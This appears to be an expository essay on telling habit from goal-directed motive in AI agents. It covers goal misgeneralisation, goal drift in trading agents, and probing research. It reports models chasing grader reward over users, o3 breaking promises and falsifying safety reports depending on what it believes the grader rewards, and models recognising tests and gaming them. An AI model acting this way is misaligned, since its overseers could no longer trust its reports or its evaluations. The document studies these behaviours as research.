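In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. A program drew a new maze each time, but the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

The mouse's behaviour could have three explanations. The mouse might pursue the *intended objective*, the cheese. It might repeat an *ingrained pattern*, a response that familiar inputs trigger regardless of what it now achieves, such as moving up and right whenever the way is clear. Or it might pursue a different objective, such as reaching the corner, which had always earned the reward in training. A mouse with that objective would also keep going to the corner after the cheese moved, because doing so would still achieve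 its objective. A tester who assumed that cheese was the only possible motive would attribute this behaviour to habit.

The result of moving the cheese is evidence against the intended objective but does not distinguish between the other two. The tester can distinguish them by keeping the corner the same and changing the route to it. The mazes already did this, since the mouse had to find an unfamiliar route each time. The mouse still reached the corner, which suggests that it was heading there. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded.

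They also worked out the difference for paths through a small grid. They calculated how probable a path would be if the agent were heading for some particular square, and how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule about what to do on each square. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

P(heading for a square | path) = p(path | heading for a square) / [p(path | heading for a square) + p(path | fixed rule)]

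This probability was 0.9999 for an agent that went to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments, and it requires the tester to list the possible objectives in advance. It also doesn't show whether the agent plans, because model-free learning could produce a mouse that finds the corner from anywhere.

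### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

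The test resembled an extinction test, except that the agent did no learning in the changed levels, so its running could not fade.

It was not clear what the agent was running towards. The training method used a second network, the *critic*, to estimate how promising each situation was. In 950 images from the game, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no detectable difference. This suggested that the agent's objective might be the wall at the end of the level. The researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through this wall. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going right every time, so it was not trying to get to the wall, even though the critic gave that spot the highest value.

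This leaves "move right", which could be either an objective or a pattern. A level with a dead end would help to show which. An agent whose objective was to get as far right as possible should go back to the left, find the other path and carry on. An agent that moved right whenever it saw a CoinRun level would keep running into the barrier. But an agent with the objective might also do that if it had never learned to turn back. The tester should therefore include some dead ends in training, with the coin still at the right-hand end, and use different ones in the test.

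### Collecting useless keys

In another of their games, the agent collected keys in a maze to open chests. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only way to earn a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay made its reward worth less.

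As in the pattern Allport described, keys were first useful to the agent as a means and seem to have become an end. The agent found keys in unfamiliar mazes, so an objective of collecting keys explains its behaviour better than a fixed sequence of moves does. But the game also displayed the keys it had already collected in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of a game trying to reach them. This looks more like a response to the sight of a key than an attempt to own more keys.

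To tell whether an agent is organised around gaining keys or drawn to the sight of them, a tester could seal one key behind a wall close to the agent and leave another further away but within reach. In the first case the agent should go to the key it can get, and in the second it should press against the wall. To check that the agent can tell what is within reach, the tester could give it a key and offer it one sealed chest and one accessible chest. If it goes to the accessible chest but still presses towards the sealed key, an inability to tell what is within reach would not explain its behaviour with the keys.

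Neither version would show that the agent *disregarded* the fact that the extra keys were useless. It had never encountered surplus keys, and its training had given it no reason to compare the number of keys with the number of chests.

### What later training changed

These agents could go wrong because their training rarely distinguished the intended objective from a substitute. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level during training was enough to make an agent seek them anywhere. The mouse needed more variation, and kept using the corner as a guide until its training had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

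Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the score on each level lies between 0 and 1, and going to the corner is wrong in 1 per cent of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops once the agent's average score is within 0.02 of the best possible could therefore produce this mouse. The argument shows only that this can happen, so it is consistent with the success of placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels.

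One proposal is to choose training levels by the agent's *regret*, the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. A program looks for levels with high regret, so if the mouse ignores the cheese, the program keeps moving the cheese away from the corner, which in effect makes the persistence test part of the training. In theory, an agent that comes within a small margin of the best result under this method loses no more than that margin when the levels change. In experiments, existing versions of the method reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it. The method also needs designers who can produce the revealing levels and score them correctly.

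Later work also gives a better reason to credit such agents with objectives. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, then offered them pairs of objects, most of which they had never been trained to find. The researchers used some of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Agents that responded erratically to new objects would not have been so consistent.

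Most of these agents trained in two stages, with a different object to find in each. After the second stage, they still tended to favour the shape or colour they had learned to pursue in the first. A tester who knew only about the second stage could easily take this for a meaningless pattern, even though the agent was pursuing something the first stage had rewarded.

### Language model agents that carry on

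A tester can tell a language model that its circumstances have changed, but cannot tell a mouse that the cheese has moved. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. A programmer turns it into an *agent* by connecting it to tools, such as ones for buying and selling shares, and running it in a loop. Each time through the loop, the model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, writes its next action, and receives the result as more text. Its main instructions usually come first, in a *system prompt*. Because the record includes the model's own earlier actions, those actions can work as a cue.

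In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents continue a temporary task after its purpose has ended. They call an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time *goal drift*. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift more narrowly, as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. In one of its examples, the agent that checks a team's answers keeps rejecting good ones.

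In the experiment by Arike and colleagues, the agent managed investments for an invented firm. Its system prompt told it to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but to maximise profits first as a step towards that goal. In one version, it had to do this until the firm's assets passed $5 billion, then notice that they had, go back to buying low-emission shares, and sell the high-emission ones. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 rounds of trading, and the researchers observed the next 10 rounds.

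One score measured drift through action by comparing the agent's purchases after the profit phase with those it made when it had pursued low emissions from the start. If the agent put 60 per cent of its budget into low-emission shares after the profit phase and 80 per cent when it had pursued low emissions throughout, the score was 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. A second score measured drift through inaction, meaning high-emission shares that the agent should have sold but kept.

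The four models, all from 2024, differed greatly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs. It failed badly to sell its old shares only after the longest profit phase, when messages from investors and others were also urging it to pursue profit. Generally, longer profit phases led to more drift, and the models drifted more through inaction than through action. But keeping old shares is weaker evidence of a pattern, because an agent can do it without repeating anything.

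The agents that kept buying profitable shares might have adopted profit as an objective, or they might have been continuing the pattern in their record. To test this, the researchers varied the record. When they filled the profit phase with one repeated word, keeping the record equally long, the agents drifted much less in most cases. When they emptied the record but left the agent with the same shares, drift no longer tended to increase with the length of the phase. So neither the distance from the instructions nor the complicated portfolio explained the drift well.

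Emptying the record does not show whether an agent was following a pattern or pursuing an objective, because it would also remove any objective the agent had picked up. In a more useful variation, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings of characters. Agents with more of these strings in their record did worse at returning to their task. Since random strings serve no objective, this suggests that agents tend to copy their earlier replies. Agents more prone to copying also tended to drift more, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

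When asked at the end what their goal was, agents that had drifted often named a mixture of profit and low emissions. This could be a sign of a new objective. It could also be a result of copying, because the answer continued a record full of profitable trades, and a tendency to copy that record could affect what an agent said about itself as well as what it bought.

If these agents were copying, their habit of buying profitable shares was unusual because it existed only in the text of one run. Training had given the model only a general tendency to continue patterns, so the habit would vanish in a new run, whereas the mouse's preference for the corner lasted from one maze to the next.

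In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with models from 2025. These models resisted messages urging them to change course and barely drifted over 30 rounds. But when they had to take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in its direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. The models had not made the earlier trades, so an objective formed while making those trades cannot explain the result. The record of those trades must have influenced them, either as a pattern to copy or as a hint about what the firm really wanted.

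Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini did not fully return to the assigned goal when the prompt was vaguer, but it consistently did when the prompt said that the budget included shares it already held. Agents also showed less inherited drift in a simulated hospital, where they had to put patients in order. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare later models because it was already too easy for the best one.

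### Changing what the model believes about the reason

Training can also lead a model to adopt high scores as a substitute objective. During training, an automated *grader* scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that does what users want will behave identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the two conflicted. A version of OpenAI's o3 model received a request for a random odd number, along with a stray note indicating that a grader rewarded even ones, and answered 4.

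To measure this tendency, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs and compared their behaviour. One test used quotation marks in Python code, where programmers can put single or double marks around text without changing how the program runs. One copy learned that the grader preferred double marks and users preferred single ones, and the other learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks. The table shows the behaviour expected under each explanation.

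| What guides the model | Grader wants double, users want single | Grader wants single, users want double |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's preference | Double | Single |
| Users' preference | Single | Double |
| An ingrained pattern | Its usual marks | Its usual marks |

The measure is the share of the first copy's answers that have double marks, minus the same share for the second copy. It should be positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and close to zero if it repeats a pattern.

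Giving the model opposite beliefs is a sharper test than removing the reason for its behaviour. If the tester removed the grader and the model carried on, it might be serving users, repeating a pattern or unaware of the change. With opposite beliefs, each of the three explanations predicts a different result. The tasks and their cues also stay exactly the same, whereas removing a coin or a grader changes what the agent sees. Because the preferences are invented, the model cannot be repeating an answer that its earlier training rewarded for the same reason.

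The researchers taught the model that the grader and users had conflicting preferences. A model that learned only what the grader preferred might assume that users wanted the same, which would leave its motive ambiguous. A similar problem arose in early trials, with a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When the researchers taught it that EU law preferred a certain style of code, it inferred that the leadership must want to follow EU law, and adopted the style.

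According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the researchers changed the beliefs by training each copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that presented the preferences of the grader and the others as fact. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, because the copies might simply have imitated that behaviour.

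The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. It was less successful on three other sets of tasks, where the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think its training had not fully overcome an existing leaning that way. The method also worked on a model that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had separately trained in a way that taught it to cheat on programming tests. On one style of code, the average difference in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for this model and 33 for the original.

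They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at four stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of these other authorities against each other. This suggests the later versions had become more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authorities in general. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

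A further experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool in order to get access to it, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
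|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

One copy of the late version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, but comparison with the other copy shows that this honesty depended heavily on what the model believed the grader rewarded. Someone who saw only the first copy might have concluded that it had a settled objective of being honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify safety reports, gave a similar result. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often, so the differences are more informative than the individual percentages.

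The method does not show why a model follows the grader. The model might do so as an end in itself, or as a means to another hidden goal, such as avoiding further training that would change it. Finding such a goal would require a test in which pursuing it meant losing the grader's approval. The evidence that this tendency grows is also limited to a single training run of one model.

### Missed changes, missing skills and recognised tests

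A difference of zero between the two copies would not prove that a model was repeating a pattern. Højmark and colleagues found that models could state the invented preferences correctly when asked but often failed to bring them up while working on a task. The researchers also considered whether later versions of o3 sided more with the grader only because they had learned the contents of the documents better, but found that this did not adequately explain the increase.

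Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried on with the old goal, while a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned at length before acting usually switched. The models that carried on may have missed the edit, or given more weight to the long record of their earlier actions. A tester could ask a copy of the model, at the moment of the change, to state its current instructions. If the copy answers correctly and the original still carries on, the original is less likely to have missed the edit.

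An agent may also know what to do and be unable to do it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by testing the necessary skills separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different answers each time. The researchers first tested how accurately it could measure a single block. From this they estimated how tall a tower it would build if it used its skill fully, and calculated

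goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

Suppose a model would build a 14-centimetre tower by choosing blocks at random and an 18-centimetre tower by using its full skill. If it builds a 17-centimetre tower, its score is (17 − 14)/(18 − 14), or 0.75. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements, although they measured well when measuring was their only task. This suggests that lack of skill was not the whole problem, unless they lacked the skill of combining several skills.

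Everitt and colleagues also considered judging how determined a model was by how many measurements it took, since psychologists measure people's motivation by how long they persist. They point out that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so a long series of measurements could be either deliberate or habitual, and a tester could mistake habit for determination.

The hardest problem arises when a model recognises the test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated the statement as a trap. One reasoned that it should follow the users because graders would reward that. It acted as a model devoted to users would have, but it was seeking the graders' reward, the motive the test was meant to detect.

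In a hypothetical example, a model devoted to the grader recognises the test 80 per cent of the time and follows users when it does, while a model devoted to users follows them 95 per cent of the time. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, seeing a model follow users lowers the probability that it is devoted to the grader only from 0.50 to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or about 0.46. Repeating the test would help little if the model recognised it for the same reason each time.

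This is one reason the researchers trained the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt. They searched the models' written reasoning for signs of doubt about the invented preferences and found no clear cases. But more capable models may learn to notice that someone has altered their beliefs, and a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down.

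## Internal evidence and controls in AI systems

If a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down, its actions and written reasoning may not reveal why it continues a behavior. But researchers can also read the numbers the network computes as it works, replace some of them and see whether its next action changes. They can copy the whole network and give each copy a different history.

### A key with no door

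Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model that anyone can download, with an examination of its internal representations. The model received a text map of a grid, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and a goal square, and had to reach the goal in as few moves as possible. It saw the whole grid at every move, so it did not need to explore or remember anything.

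The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as one would expect of an agent with limited skill. The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed grids, or swapped the start and the goal, all of which left the task equally difficult. In 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. The researchers conclude that the model responded to the task and not to incidental features of the grids. However, a model that favoured moving right could also show no change in average performance. If goals lay to the left as often as to the right in the original grids, it would do better on some reflected grids and worse on others.

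Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, leaving the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal, but 75 per cent of the rest went towards the key.

In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. This suggests that the key attracted the model, but the evidence would be stronger if we knew how often it took the same route without the key. The model reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs with the key and 76 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

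Removing the door is a persistence test because it makes the key useless but leaves it in view. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in games, and that this ingrained pattern sometimes interfered with the goal in the prompt. But the prompt still contained instructions on how keys and doors worked, with emphasis on the need to pick up the key before opening the door. A model that misapplied these instructions would fetch the key to reach the goal, much as an uninformed Martin would still buy the newspaper for Ruth. If a tester added a sentence saying that the key opens nothing, and the model then ignored the key, a mistaken belief would be the more likely explanation.

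### Recovering a map and a plan

The researchers used *probes* to find out what information about the grid the model had encoded. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a particular fact from a network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes while processing an input.

One probe predicted what was on each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason, with about 70 per cent accuracy. It was good at locating the agent and the goal, although it often marked neighbouring squares too, and worse at locating walls. When it was limited to a single square for the goal, its average error was less than two squares, even on the largest grids. In one comparison, the probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the model had reasoned about its move, perhaps because the model no longer needed a map of the grid once it had chosen a move.

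Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map that the probe recovered. They infer that many of the model's failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

Even a wrong map would make many of the model's mistakes look correct by chance, since on an open grid two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to any given square. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the recovered map did, at about 87 per cent against 83, so the probe had evidently missed some of the information the model was using.

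Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 42 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe got all of the first five moves right 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. However, random guessing is a weak baseline for sequences when an agent often makes the same move several times in a row.

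A probe can show that activations contain information about a goal, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but replacing them in every layer did. However, replacing all the activations for the description of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so this reveals little about how the model represents its goal. The researchers conclude that the relevant information is spread across layers.

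### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Arghal and colleagues knew which goal to look for because they had assigned it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score that a tester can calculate for any suspected goal. The score measures how much attributing that goal to a system helps us predict its behaviour. It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps in this way.

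In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row, and cheese appears on the left or the right with equal probability. Someone who thinks that the mouse wants cheese predicts that it will go towards it with some probability *p*. The researchers don't assume that a goal-directed mouse is perfect, so they choose the *p* that best fits its behaviour. The score is then

score = average log of the probability that the goal hypothesis gives to the mouse's actual move − log(1 / number of possible moves)

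For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best *p* is 0.8, and the score using natural logarithms is

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its moves just as well. With more than two options, each option's predicted probability is proportional to exp(β × its expected value), and the researchers choose the β that fits best.

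A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for cheese, because the position of the cheese does not help to predict the mouse's moves, and 0.69 for being on the left. But if the cheese is always on the left, the mouse scores 0.69 for both. The mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained to go to the top right corner would have the same ambiguous result in its training mazes. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, should still predict behaviour after the situation changes. So the score cannot replace the persistence test, but a tester could calculate it before and after moving the cheese.

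The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. In a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal. The agent still played perfectly, but its score for that goal fell because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is trying to succeed.

The tester must also choose sensible candidate goals. An agent that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing that, and Brett's watchman would score very well for switching off lights. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let testers exclude the agent's own actions from the candidates. The definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) adds a condition that testers can also check from behaviour. An agent intends an outcome only if it can influence that outcome and the outcome affects the agent's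 utility, meaning how well it does by its own standards.

### Whether there is a goal to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that wants cheese may wander just like one that does not. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, an observer cannot tell from its moves whether it wanted to end up there.

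These cases show that some situations provide no evidence about a goal. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, describing their score as a measure of evidence and saying that a low score doesn't prove the goal is absent. A tester can avoid such cases by choosing a situation in which the goal would make a difference. Rajcic and Søgaard think a score like Everitt and colleagues', which compares an agent's results with what its skills allow, might avoid some of these problems. But that score covers only the goal given in the prompt, so it would not reveal a hidden one.

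Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, it may be satisfied with cheese tomorrow, or it may be after relief from hunger. These are different goals, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit all of them.

They also consider two mice in the same grid, each of which can see what the other does. One mouse's best move now depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the first will do. The calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

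On one view, looking inside an AI system does not solve the problem of telling habit from motive. Two networks might pursue the same goal through different internal workings, so a probe that worked on one could fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing it as cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained probes to identify, from a network's weights (the connection strengths adjusted during training), which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and the researchers conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

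That conclusion is too strong. A network's weights determine what it does with any input, so running it on examples of both tasks could probably have identified which one was its own. The weights therefore held the information in some form, even though the probes could not extract it. Arghal and colleagues applied their probes to an easier problem, reading the activations of a single network while it worked.

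One practical answer to the objection about descriptions is to turn each question about the cheese into a test. Swapping the piece for another tests whether any cheese will do. Feeding the mouse something else first tests whether it wants relief from hunger, and offering it a yellow sponge tests whether it is only after something yellow. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Whether a mouse would turn round if the cheese moved is a fact about the mouse and doesn't depend on what an observer calls its goal.

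A tester who tries these changes may still be unable to name a single goal. She might find that the mouse pursues cheddar and brie, ignores the sponge, and stops when it is full. That is enough to predict what it will do in many new situations, and she doesn't need to choose between descriptions that give the same predictions for all of them. If there are two mice, she can make one follow a fixed script while she tests the other, although the other may behave differently with a real rival.

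Kenton and colleagues' definition needs a time limit to separate motive from habit, because a rat with a strong habit will also adapt once it has pressed the lever often enough without getting food. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these scores can be useful in suitable settings, as long as researchers state their assumptions.

### A devaluation experiment for machines

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, have designed an experiment that would change an agent's history, its reward and its internal workings. They have not run it, so what follows are predictions and not results. They want to know whether weak goal-directed control or excess habit could produce the persistence of Gillan's patients with OCD. The experiment has three steps:

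1. Reward an agent for giving certain responses to certain cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
2. Make one of the outcomes worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent.
3. Present the cues again without any feedback, as in an extinction test.

The table shows what Schulz and Scheuber expect from an agent that goes on responding for the worthless outcome.

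| Explanation | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Effect of silencing the pathway from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Little or none, since the agent ignores the loss of value even after brief training | Poor | The agent still ignores the loss of value |
| Excess habit | The agent ignores the loss of value only after long training | Intact | The agent takes account of the loss of value again |

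If goal-directed control is weak, the agent has a poor record of the reward each response brings. The record is poor from the start, so extra practice makes little difference. *Silencing* (switching off) the pathway that links the cue directly to the response does not help either, because the agent still lacks the knowledge to choose better.

If habit is too strong, the agent has learned what each response earns, but after long practice the cue triggers the response anyway. Silencing the habit pathway lets the agent act on what it has learned, as in the rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum.

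The table does not cover every possibility. A model-free agent, which has no record of which outcome each response earns, would fit the first row in every column. It has no goal-directed control, but everything it does depends on stored values, which many researchers would call habit. Schulz and Scheuber also leave out the account on which repetition alone strengthens habits, because it makes the same predictions here as excess habit. The two-key experiment, in which the more common response earns less, would better separate these two accounts.

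### Copies that only read about the training

A language model's training text probably includes descriptions of rats and people who keep responding for worthless rewards after long practice. A model trained at length might therefore reproduce that behavior without having formed a habit. This problem did not arise in Adams's experiments on overtraining, because the rats had no exposure to such descriptions.

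To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber propose a *told copy*, a copy of the model from before the training that reads a description of the training instead of going through it, then takes the same test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model keeps responding for the worthless outcome in 20 per cent of trials after brief training and 70 per cent after long training. If told copies that read about brief and long training do so in 25 and 65 per cent of trials respectively, reading alone produces most of the effect, and the experiment is little evidence that the trained model has a habit. If both told copies do so in 20 per cent of trials, the training probably had an effect that the description did not.

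The tester must first check that the told copy can use a similar description on some other task, since a small model might ignore it. Even if it can, a description in the prompt can affect a model differently from training that changes the weights, so a told copy that behaves normally does not completely rule out the influence of text.

Another check is to ask models from other developers to predict the results. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a published study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read relaxation exercises. Three other models, which reported no knowledge of the study, predicted the direction and size of both changes for a human reader. GPT-4 may therefore have given the answers that published writing would lead one to expect. Schulz and Scheuber also examined 43 studies of machines and found that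 none of those on text-trained models had tested and ruled out this explanation.

In the devaluation experiment, other models might well predict that the agent will ignore the loss of value only after long training and will still know what each response earns, because the literature describes habits this way. A match in the first two columns of the table would then be weak evidence of excess habit. Højmark and colleagues reduced a similar problem by using contrastive beliefs that rely on invented preferences.

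Silencing is more informative because the agent receives the same input before and after, so nothing it read there can explain a change in its behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber compare this with research on *learned helplessness*, the passivity of animals given shocks they could not escape. One explanation was that the animals had learned that nothing they did mattered. The other was that passivity is the normal response to prolonged shock, and that animals able to stop the shocks learn to overcome it.

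Decades of behavioural experiments did not show which of these explanations was right. Amat and colleagues then silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while they could end their shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to do this, but a day later, in a new task, they were as passive as rats that had never had control. This supported the second explanation.

Silencing needs a control too, because it might damage the agent. Suppose that before silencing, an agent responds in 90 per cent of trials for an outcome that still has value and in 80 per cent for a worthless one. If the figures afterwards are 85 and 15 per cent, the agent has begun to take account of value. If both are 15 per cent, silencing has suppressed responding in general. The tester should also check that the agent can still do unrelated tasks.

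### Copying, resetting and replaying

A researcher can give short and long practice to two identical copies of a network, whereas the short-practice and long-practice groups in a human experiment contain different people, who differ in much besides practice. The researcher can also give both copies the same practice and change only the reward for it. Dickinson needed a second experiment to separate the effects of pressing and eating in his rats.

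*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) shows how closely researchers can control a model's training history. In one experiment, Schulz trained pairs of copies of a small language model on the same answers in the same order, with the same number of rewards. One copy was rewarded for a particular sequence of answers, while the other received rewards regardless of its answers. He then cleared the prompt and reset the training algorithm, so only the weights carried over, and trained both copies on a new task. The copy whose rewards had depended on its answers learned faster in all 16 pairs. The experiment measured how fast the copies learned, not whether they had formed habits, and it had no told copy. But the same method could vary whether rewards depended on a practised response and then test whether the response persisted.

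Resetting can also show where a pattern is stored. If a model keeps doing something in a new conversation with an empty record, the cause is in its weights. If it stops, the cause was probably in the earlier conversation's text, as with the investment agents that seemed to copy their own trades.

Nobody could find out what Brett's watchman would have done on Tuesday if someone had been at the desk. But a tester can save a software agent's state and run the agent from that point a hundred times with the office empty and a hundred times with it occupied. She needs many runs because language models usually generate text partly at random, so identical copies given the same input can act differently.

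Replaying a moment like this shows only what an agent would do in other circumstances, so it still doesn't settle cases like the parent who feeds her child from love but would do so from duty if love failed. Access to a network's workings could in principle settle such a case, much as looking at a hospital's generator shows whether the hospital is running on it. But the tester has to know which part of the network corresponds to the backup motive.

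Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current networks rarely have separate parts for goals and habits. Arghal and colleagues could not change even a single move by replacing the activations in one layer. If the same connections help the agent both to remember what each response earns and to respond automatically to a cue, silencing them will affect both. An agent with excess habit might then keep ignoring a reward's loss of value because silencing had also damaged its knowledge of what each response earns, and the tester would wrongly conclude that its goal-directed control had been weak all along. A similar problem arises in rats, where the infralimbic cortex seems to matter for well-practised actions, whether goal-directed or habitual.

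If a system has no separable parts, the tester has only the first two columns of the table, where a language model may be reproducing what was in its training text. She could rule out that influence by running the experiment on an agent never trained on text, such as the simulated mouse, but she would still have to find a pathway in the mouse's network that she could silence without also removing its information about cheese.
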